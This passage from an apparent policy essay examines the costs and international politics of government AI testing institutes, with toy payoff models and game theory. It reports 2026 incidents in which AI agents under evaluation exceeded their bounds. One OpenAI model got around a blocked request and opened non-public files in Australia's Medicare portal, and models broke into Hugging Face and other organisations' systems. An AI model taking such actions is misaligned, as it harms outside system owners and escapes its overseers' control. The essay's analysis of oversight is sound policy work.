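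That may be changing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quotes two former officials as saying the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people expect this to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings. Both could happen, in which case the government would make better use of its experts but everyone else would have less reason to believe them.

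A state with its own institute also doesn't have to accept a foreign government's word that a model is safe, but the institute needs access to the model to test it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, which had never happened with an Anthropic model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep several new models from foreign partners until American officials had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared, and the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Still, the world's best-funded institute can evidently lose access at short notice because of a foreign government's decision.

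An institute may also influence how others test AI. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and anyone who uses it adopts some of the institute's choices about how to set up a test and record the results. The institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund totals more than £27 million, with support from Canadian and Australian bodies, and that its first round covers 60 projects in eight countries. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence", but techUK is an industry group that had asked the government to increase the institute's funding, so its praise isn't strong evidence. It is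 also hard to name a technical standard that would have been different without the institute.

### What an institution costs

The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million. ABC News says the American budget is about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth because it includes a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. Both governments may soon spend more. Britain promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The bill that would establish the American centre in law would provide $20 million a year, though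 the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

These sums are small if the tests work and somebody acts on the results. Suppose an institute with the British budget tests ten models a year. With the test that catches 80%, it gains 26.5 units a year, so it pays for itself if a unit is worth about £2.5 million, which means a dangerous release does about £250 million of harm. With the test that catches 30%, a dangerous release would have to do about £1.65 billion of harm for the institute to pay for itself. If nobody acts on the results, the state loses the £66 million, less whatever its officials' expertise is worth.

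Individual tests can be fairly cheap. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Given the centre's budget, the average evaluation must have cost it less than $1 million, though cheap evaluations may also be shallow.

Stein and colleagues estimated that running a set of benchmark questions takes one to three people for a week. They estimated that each of the most demanding tests, such as having weapons experts probe a model at length, takes 10 to 100 people for a month. They listed four tests of that size. A body that ran all four on ten models a year would need between 33 and 333 full-time staff, not counting anyone to judge the results.

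They also made a second estimate by counting the staff who do comparable work in other American industries and scaling the numbers to the AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion. The ratio for aviation gave 600 to 900 people, the ratio for medical devices gave 100 to 200, and the ratio for cybersecurity at nuclear plants gave 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a public body with a remit as large as America's would need hundreds of auditing staff if it did the critical tests itself. They rightly call the figures rough, since the second estimate would double if AI companies doubled their prices and sold the same models to the same customers.

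Finding experts who can test models may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that they could easily earn more at a private company. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". That would bring in people with recent experience, but some of them would presumably return to the companies whose models they had tested.

Delay also costs money. If every model had to wait for its test, at a cost of half a unit, the gain from the better test would fall from 2.65 to 2.15, and the weaker test's gain of 0.4 would become a loss of 0.1.

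A state can also waste effort by repeating what developers already do. Suppose a developer runs the better test itself and holds back every model that fails. Of each 1,000 models, 865 pass, and 10 of those are dangerous. If the state runs a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, it catches 8 of the 10 but also blocks about 86 safe models. The country avoids 800 units of harm but gives up about 935 units of benefit, so the second test makes it worse off. A public body is more useful if it looks for things the developer missed, or if the developer can repair the models that fail. With repairs at one unit each, the second test would produce a net gain of about 0.7 units per model.

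Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. To find out whether a model can break into networks, testers have to let it try, and it may target a network outside the test. This happened in July 2026 in the UK institute's own evaluations of OpenAI models. OpenAI writes that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs. A state that wants to test for such abilities therefore also needs good security engineers, who are also expensive.

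### Host and non-host states

A state can do more about a model that fails a test if it hosts the developer. The United States can act against an American developer to take a model away from users everywhere. A state that doesn't host the developer can at most keep the model out of its own market, and attackers elsewhere can still use it against that state's banks.

Even so, a non-host state can gain from a warning. Suppose it can't stop any release, but whenever a model fails the better test, it spends one unit on protection, such as patching government systems, and this halves the harm if the model is dangerous. Per 1,000 models, it spends 135 units and avoids 2,000 units of harm, a gain of about 1.87 per model. This is about 70% of the 2.65 that a state can gain by blocking releases. Such measures are realistic. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites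 after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times. A government with earlier warning might have had time to patch its sites and keep them running.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed what non-host states had done as of 30 July 2026, covering twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya, Brazil and the EU. The twenty also include Britain, an awkward case because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

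Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions studied have provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 136 in total. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party; some count as both because they offer a choice. Twenty-three provisions create institutes, toolkits or test programmes without imposing any obligations.

Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but its detailed findings include the Korean one.) Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

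Most of these states fund tests but don't require any decision to follow from the results. They may still gain something, because a developer may repair a flaw without a legal duty to do so. Schwab and colleagues also recorded the contents of the texts rather than how people respond to them, and the two can differ greatly. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

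Some states act without authority over developers by setting rules for the AI their governments buy or use. Japan requires companies that want to sell generative AI to the government to pass checks before release and again after a major update. New South Wales requires its agencies to assess the AI systems they use, including whether a system can be shut down without resisting. These rules affect a foreign developer only if it wants to sell to the government, but they attach a consequence to a bad result, which most of the new institutes can't do.

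### The case for buying or borrowing

A small state has good reason not to copy Britain. Testing a model takes as many people for Estonia as for the United States, but Estonia has far fewer people to protect. Suppose a country has a fiftieth of Britain's population and that harm is proportional to population. An institute with the British budget would pay for itself there only if a dangerous release did at least £250 million of harm in that country, which would mean £12.5 billion of harm in Britain. The institute would also have to recruit testers from a much smaller pool, and a developer with limited time for outside testers would have little reason to put it first.

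Such a country could hire a private auditor to answer questions that nobody else will ask, such as whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Estonian. It could send two or three officials to work at a larger institute for a year, use published tools such as Singapore's AI Verify, and read the results of other countries' tests. It could also make companies pay for outside reviews. Schwab and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the banks it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. They also summarise the argument of Anton Leicht, a critic of how such states have approached AI, that countries without a frontier developer can achieve most by governing how AI is used. Officials who supervise banks and hospitals are better placed to do that than a national laboratory.

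The main weakness of this approach is that a state has to know enough to judge the tests it is buying. An official who can't tell a thorough test from a shallow one will probably buy the cheaper one, and may then trust the result too much. A state can also lose access to expertise it borrows. When the UK institute lost access to Mythos 5.1, any country that had planned to rely on the institute's results lost them too.

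Both problems require some permanent staff, but far fewer than hundreds. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies that mostly oversee private auditors need fewer people, and that a larger share of them can be generalists. Their scaled staffing estimates for accounting and for credit ratings are each below 30 people for a market the size of America's. A small state could start with even fewer, provided they can question a foreign report, commission their own test and get a minister to act on what they find.

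## How does harm across borders change the decision?

The example so far has assumed that all the gains and losses fall on one country. In practice, some fall on other countries, so a host state that counts only its own share may decide differently.

### How harm and benefits cross borders

Many people use models that run in another country. A clinic in Nairobi might send its questions to a data centre in Virginia, and a wrong answer could harm a patient in Kenya. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model in their own country, and the developer can no longer correct the copy or switch it off. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot misinforms patients, the company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law is unsettled on whether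 Meta is too.

People can also use a model to attack targets in other countries. A criminal in one country may use a model from a second country to rob a bank in a third, and the bank's customers may never have used AI. An AI agent can also attack a foreign target without anyone intending it, as Australia experienced in 2026.

Finally, many countries may depend on the same supplier. If hospitals in twenty countries use one model to sort referrals, a faulty update reaches all of them on the same day. These countries also depend on the supplier's government. When the United States put export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, users abroad lost access to both models, and their own governments had no part in the decision.

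Benefits cross borders too, but unevenly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A country where few people use AI gets little of the benefit, but attackers can still use AI against its ministries.

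### Why a host state might not test

Suppose the host state receives 60% of the benefit, through its users and its developers' profits, and bears 20% of the harm. If developers release 1,000 models untested, the host gets 6,000 units of benefit and suffers 1,000 of harm, a net benefit of 5 per model. The rest of the world gets 4,000 units of benefit and suffers 4,000 of harm, a net benefit of 0.

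Now the host tests every model with the better test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, and blocks those that fail. It avoids 800 units of harm but gives up 810 units of benefit, so its average falls from 5 to 4.99. The rest of the world's average rises from 0 to 2.66. The world as a whole gains 2.65 per model, as before, but the host has no reason to test, even if testing costs it nothing.

The host gains from blocking only if its share of the harm is more than about a third of its share of the benefit. A host that gets 60% of the benefit, for example, gains from blocking only if it bears more than about 20% of the harm.

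| Host's share of benefit | Host's share of harm | Host's average, untested | Host's average, tested | Host's gain | Rest of the world's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5.50 | 5.09 | −0.41 | 3.06 |
| 60% | 20% | 5.00 | 4.99 | −0.01 | 2.66 |
| 60% | 25% | 4.75 | 4.94 | 0.19 | 2.46 |
| 60% | 40% | 4.00 | 4.79 | 0.79 | 1.86 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.00 | 6.72 | −0.28 | 2.93 |
| 40% | 20% | 3.00 | 3.26 | 0.26 | 2.39 |

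These shares are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which probably differ by type of harm. Attackers who want money have good reason to target American companies, so the United States may bear a large share of the harm from cyberattacks. But it has only about 4% of the world's people, so it would have only about 4% of the deaths in a pandemic that killed people at the same rate everywhere.

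But a host with such a small share of the harm may still test if the total harm is great enough. With 60% of the benefit and 4% of the harm, it gains from blocking a dangerous release that would do more than about 506 units of harm, roughly five times the figure in the example. So a host has less reason to test for moderate harms that fall mostly abroad, such as fraud against foreign pensioners, than for disasters that it would share.

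The result also changes if the developer can repair every failed model with one unit of delay. The host then loses only 81 units per 1,000 models and still avoids 800 units of harm, a gain of about 0.72 units per model. It would want the tests but might not want to pay for them. If an institute with the British budget of £66 million tests ten models a year, it pays for itself from the host's point of view only if a dangerous release does about £920 million of harm worldwide, compared with £170 million from the world's point of view. If the true figure is between the two, the world would gain from an institute that the host has no reason to fund.

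A host can also test too much. In the earlier case, where only 1% of models are dangerous, blocking makes the world 0.27 units per model worse off. But a host with 30% of the benefit and 60% of the harm would gain about 0.16 from blocking, while everyone else would lose about 0.43. This is less likely for a country with large AI companies, since their profits raise its share of the benefit, but if it happens, foreign users have no vote there.

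### When the test does the damage

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when the system rejected some of its requests. The model got around the restriction and opened non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

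After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing old test and training runs, and in August it discovered the Medicare breach. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The agency that runs Medicare took almost 36 hours to notice the email, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and then took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September.

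OpenAI chose to run the agent and gained whatever knowledge came from the work. Australian officials had to check the flaw, search the logs, investigate and plan a replacement for the portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI said it was also spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its records, and it has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. But OpenAI decided when to look for incidents and when to disclose them. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

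A rule that every model must pass a test before release wouldn't have prevented the OpenAI breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, so the harm came from evaluation, which such a rule would require more of. Australia had its own institute by then, but the institute didn't help discover the breach.

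Other tests have harmed outsiders too. OpenAI's internal cyber tests led to a break-in at Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face is an American company, at least some of the harm fell in the country with authority over OpenAI, and Hugging Face could complain to its own government. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given the model real internet access. Hiring an outside tester therefore doesn't protect bystanders unless the tester is careful too. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May.

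The UK institute's runs in July 2026 show that a public body can also put outsiders at risk. During the runs, OpenAI models acted outside the test and reached other people's systems. Britain wanted the information, but the owners of those systems had not agreed to take the risk. Because the models act over the internet, the owners could have been in any country.

Suppose each test in the example does 0.1 units of harm on average, all of it to people in other countries. The world's gain from the better test falls from 2.65 to 2.55, but the testing state's own payoff doesn't change, so it has no reason of its own to spend anything on isolating the test from the internet. A state that wants other countries to welcome its testing would have to accept some responsibility for accidents, for instance by promising to report them and pay for repairs.

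### Four reasons to act internationally

Not every problem that crosses a border needs an international solution. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, point out that cooperation is complex and costly, and try to identify the issues where it is worth the trouble. They compare nine areas of AI policy on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

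- cross-border externalities;
- regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move their work to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules;
- uneven governance capacity, since some states have far fewer experts and officials than others;
- interoperability, which means that one country's rules, tests and results can be used with another's.

One analysis of nine areas finds strong benefits from international action in five, including model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits in the other four, including data privacy and bias mitigation.

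The example supports the argument from externalities, but only for some shares. In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, the economist Dani Rodrik writes that education policies, speed limits and fuel taxes all affect other countries, yet people normally regard them as domestic matters. An effect on foreigners therefore isn't enough to justify international rules. It must also lead a government to the wrong decision. A host with 60% of the benefit and 25% of the harm tests without a treaty, even though foreigners bear the other three quarters of the harm. If its share of the harm is 20%, it doesn't test, and foreigners need some way to change its decision. Since the host would lose only 0.01 per model by testing, a very small payment would be enough.

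Regulatory arbitrage undermines some tests more than others. If a country requires a test before a model goes on sale there, a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. A country that regulates training or internal testing has less protection, because a developer could do that work elsewhere and bring in the finished model. The incidents of 2026 happened during training or internal testing.

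Uneven capacity is probably the best reason to share evaluations. Most countries can't afford to test frontier models thoroughly, and the result of a British test is just as informative in Kenya. But sharing results doesn't ensure that a country will act on a warning quickly. Australia is rich and has an AI institute, yet news of the breach took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. A country with weaker administration might take longer, however good the test was.

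Interoperability would save developers from running slightly different tests for every market, but it could also lead states to miss the same dangerous models. A second state that runs its own test can catch most of the dangerous models that pass the first one, as in the earlier example, but it catches none of them if it repeats the same test and gets the same results. States could agree on how to describe and report tests while still using different ones, which would keep much of the saving and avoid this problem.

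### What a non-host state can do alone

A non-host state can make access to its market conditional on safety. Take a state that has 10% of the world's benefit from AI and bears 10% of the harm. If it bans the 135 models per 1,000 that fail the better test, it gives up 135 units of benefit. The 40 dangerous models among them would have caused it 400 units of harm, but the ban prevents only the harm from domestic use. If that is half of the harm, the state avoids 200 units and has a net gain of 65. If it is a quarter, the state avoids 100 and has a net loss of 35. A ban is worthwhile only against models that do more than about a third of their harm through domestic use. Bad medical advice might meet this condition, but cyberattacks from abroad probably don't.

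Threatening a ban can achieve more than imposing one. If the developer repairs failed models to keep its customers, and the delay from each repair again loses the world one unit, the state avoids all 400 units of harm and loses only 13.5. Other countries also benefit if the developer sells the same version everywhere. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes this as one form of the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide because maintaining different versions is expensive. In the other form, foreign governments copy the EU's rules. Developers are more likely to apply a change worldwide if it is made to the model itself than if it is a filter, which they could switch on only for European users.

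Not every state can make this threat. *AI regulation* assumes that companies may comply with a state's rules, evade them or leave. A developer that would lose a tenth of its revenue by leaving has good reason to repair its AI model, but leaving may be cheaper if it would lose only a thousandth.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could limit its own work by normally relying on credible assurances from foreign regulators, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. This approach would suit a state with few testers, but it depends on foreign regulators giving credible assurances, and an American institute that can't publish its assessments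 currently offers little assurance.

### The EU's powers and their use so far

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is based in the EU, but both want to sell there. Developers have had duties under the AI Act since 2025, though the European Commission could investigate and punish breaches only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access models for its own evaluations and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The most severe measure is to withdraw a model from the EU market, which RANE's *EU Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026) lists among the new powers.

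So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. On 6 November it asked both companies for details of the summer's incidents, including how many had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

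In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The European Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet imposed sanctions.

Four months is a short time for an investigation, but some of the EU's difficulties won't disappear with practice, because developers can't report information they don't have. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that developers had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the EU still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

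It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions, and that experts therefore doubt it applies. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during a test, but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek adds that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, which may give the Commission another basis for applying the Act. If courts read the Act narrowly, the EU could withdraw a dangerous product but might have no remedy under the Act if an internal agent did to a European ministry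 what OpenAI's did to Medicare.

The companies and the Commission may also disagree about what testing the Act requires. Virkkunen described having outside experts test very capable models as an obligation, but NPR had reported that the Act only recommends it. If she is right, the EU can require much of what American developers have so far offered voluntarily.

The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so before imposing a fine, the Commission also has to consider how the United States might respond, perhaps in areas unrelated to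 AI.

### Procurement and liability

A state whose market is smaller than the EU's can still set conditions for what its own government buys, as Japan does. A contract could require a developer to report incidents within two days, even when they involve models the government hasn't bought. That would have helped Australia, where the incident involved an internal agent. But attackers can also use models from developers that have no contract with the government.

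Liability applies after harm has happened. If foreign victims could make developers pay, the host state would count more of the harm as its own, because the payments would reduce its companies' profits. Suppose the host receives 60% of the benefit and directly bears 10% of the harm. If its developers had to compensate foreign victims for 12% of their losses, its total share of the harm would rise to 20.8%, and the better test would be barely worth having. The developers would also have more reason to test and repair their models without being told to.

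But victims would find it hard to collect damages. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He would have had to find a court with authority over an American company, establish which country's law applied, and attribute the chatbot's words to OpenAI. The claim never went ahead. Someone whose bank account was emptied by an unknown attacker using an unknown model would have a much weaker case.

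Other industries have found ways around some of these problems. Tran discusses strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, and compensation funds like those for people injured by vaccines. Nuclear accidents have their own international conventions, and governments sometimes cover losses that are too large for private insurers. Tran doubts these arrangements will transfer easily to AI. Governments can justify spending public money on vaccine injuries because vaccination protects everyone, but it is less obvious why taxpayers should insure a private company's chatbot. States competing over AI may also refuse to make their own companies pay foreigners.

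Liability also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about harm that only they know about. OpenAI's email to Australia led to a task force, a public apology and a review of whether the company had broken Australian law. If it had also led automatically to a large bill, the next developer might search its old records less thoroughly. A state that relies on liability therefore also needs a duty to report, with a penalty for silence that is larger than the liability a developer would face by reporting. Australia is considering such a duty, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. By October, under public pressure but no new law, the company was already reporting faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

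## How does one state's choice depend on others?

A state deciding whether to fund an evaluation institution has to guess what other states will do. If Britain will find a model's flaws anyway, Germany may not need to look for them. But if another country is about to release a dangerous, untested model, careful testing in Germany may achieve very little. Foreign testing can therefore make a German institute redundant or worth building, depending on how the two countries' efforts combine.

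### When one good test serves everyone

Suppose two states are each considering an institution that costs 1 unit (unrelated to the units in the earlier example). If at least one state builds it, each gains 1.5 units, because the results are equally useful in both countries. A second institution adds no further benefit. A state that builds therefore nets 0.5 units, while a state that leaves the work to the other nets 1.5.

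Each state would rather build an institution than have none, but would much rather the other state built it. There are two stable outcomes, one in which only the first state builds and one in which only the second does, and the game doesn't determine which will occur. If the states can't agree, each may end up choosing at random. Suppose each builds with probability one third. A state that doesn't build then gets 1.5 units a third of the time, for an average of 0.5, which is also what it would get by building. Neither has a reason to change its odds, so game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Neither state builds 44% of the time (two thirds times two thirds), and both build 11% of the time, wasting a unit. Each state gets 0.5 units on average, but would have got 1 if they had split the cost of one institution.

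With more states, it becomes more likely that none of them builds an institution. With ten states and the same numbers, one institution would bring 15 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost. But in the mixed equilibrium, each state builds one with a probability of only about 4%, and 64% of the time no state does.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the best-shot rule, since only the largest single effort counts. Developing a new test method fits the rule well, because once one institute has worked out how to measure whether a model helps amateurs grow viruses, the others can copy the method. Finding a jailbreak in a model used worldwide also fits, provided the developer then repairs the model everywhere.

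The game is different if one state values the institution much more than the others do. A state that gains 5 units from the institution will build it whatever the others do, while a neighbour that gains 0.8 never will. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. The United States would have good reason to pay the full cost of deflecting it, so the world wouldn't need a treaty to share that cost.

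Britain's early start on AI testing looks a little like a best-shot game, in which the largest single effort serves everyone and other states have little reason to add their own. But other governments then built institutes too, which the game doesn't predict. The most likely explanation is that the benefits of testing are only partly shared. When a developer fixes a flaw that an institute found, users everywhere benefit, but the advice the institute gives its own ministers doesn't reach other governments. A government that relies on a foreign institute can also suddenly lose access to its work.

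### When one untested release can harm everyone

Now suppose each state gains 1.5 units only if both build. This could be the case if each hosts a developer that could publish the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens. If one state checks its developer and the other doesn't, dangerous weights still get out, and the careful state is 1 unit worse off. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule, because the smallest effort determines the result. The same rule applies to guarding weights against theft when several countries hold copies.

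There are again two stable outcomes, but here either both states build or neither does. A state should build only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to build. If the effort worked only when all ten states built, each would have to be about 96% sure of each of the other nine.

The ordinary case lies between these, and in it efforts add up. If each institute finds different flaws in the same models, two institutes are worth twice as much as one. Suppose each institute gives each state 0.75 units of benefit but costs the state that builds it 1 unit. The two states then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither builds an institute although both would be better off if both did.

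| A state's net gain | Both build | Only it builds | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Efforts add up | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people left to themselves provide too little of a public good, but that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case and larger under the best-shot rule. Nobody can free-ride in a weakest-link game, because anyone who slacks also lowers his own result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules on human players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

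This is too optimistic for AI, because states don't move in turn and watch each other, and they don't know how much a foreign government would give up by showing restraint. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies a weakest-link game in which players know only their own costs. It finds several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

The risk also grows with the number of possible weak links. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome even if most of the others judge correctly. If each of 72 programmes had an independent 1% chance of wrongly releasing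 something dangerous, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one did. Most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier, so the real number of weak links is probably smaller, but open weights and cheaper computing could increase it.

Barrett's main example of a weakest-link problem is smallpox. The world could stop vaccinating only after the last country had stopped the disease, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. By the same reasoning, a state with a good institute may gain more from training another country's testers than from hiring more of its own. But training may not help if the other country is a host state that gets most of the profit from a release and little of the harm. Governments wanted to be rid of smallpox and lacked money, whereas such a state may have plenty of testers but not want to use them.

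### Moving out and spreading rules

Developers have not moved so far. If they can, a strict state risks losing them to a lax one, a problem known as regulatory arbitrage. Suppose a host state gains 1 unit from requiring tests if its developer stays, and loses 4 units of tax and jobs if the developer leaves. The requirement is worthwhile only if the developer is less than 20% likely to leave. If the neighbouring state requires the same tests, the developer has less reason to go, so each state's rule lowers the other's risk of losing its developer.

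There is little evidence that developers leave a state to escape its rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. No frontier developer has clearly moved its headquarters to escape a testing rule. But hardly any state has imposed such a rule, so this doesn't show that developers would stay if a state did.

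Cases of developers withholding products are better documented. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, then restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. Both disputes were about personal data, and a limit on what a company may train on is a different burden from a safety test that takes a few weeks. These cases are therefore better evidence of whether developers will withhold products than of which tests would make them do so.

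The Brussels effect, by which a large market's rules spread abroad, depends on how much it costs to comply with those rules. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in the EU, and the EU requires a safeguard that would cost $50 million a year to apply everywhere. Maintaining a separate European version would cost $80 million a year, so the developer applies the safeguard everywhere, and users in Brazil get it too. If applying it everywhere cost $300 million, the developer would make the European version instead, and users in Brazil would not get the safeguard. The developer would leave the EU only if staying cost more than the $1 billion it makes there.

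A small state can free-ride on a large market's rule when the required safeguards are cheap, but for expensive safeguards it needs its own rule or an agreement with its neighbours.

### Rivals who know how close they are

Even if no developer relocates, testing takes time, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. An evaluation institution also produces information about who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to the first transformative AI in which such information can make disaster more likely.

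In this model, each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity". With enmity at 1, losing is as bad as disaster, and with enmity at 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

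Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01 divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. But the cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does half the time in a race of two. With enmity at 1, the gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of μ/2. If μ is 2 or more, both teams choose complete safety, because capability affects who wins so much that cutting safety gains them little.

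If each team knows its own capability, weak teams cut corners to compensate, while strong teams are more careful. The danger therefore comes from races in which even the winner is weak.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team bases its safety level only on its lead over the runner-up. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows it to choose a safety level of 0.3, at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety further. A lead of 1 or more allows it to be completely safe. Close races are therefore very dangerous, however capable both teams are.

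The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. But developers in 2026 know a good deal about their own models, so it is more useful to compare knowing only one's own capability with knowing everyone's. The difference between these two is smaller, and in the last row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little, the race is safer when everyone's capability is known.

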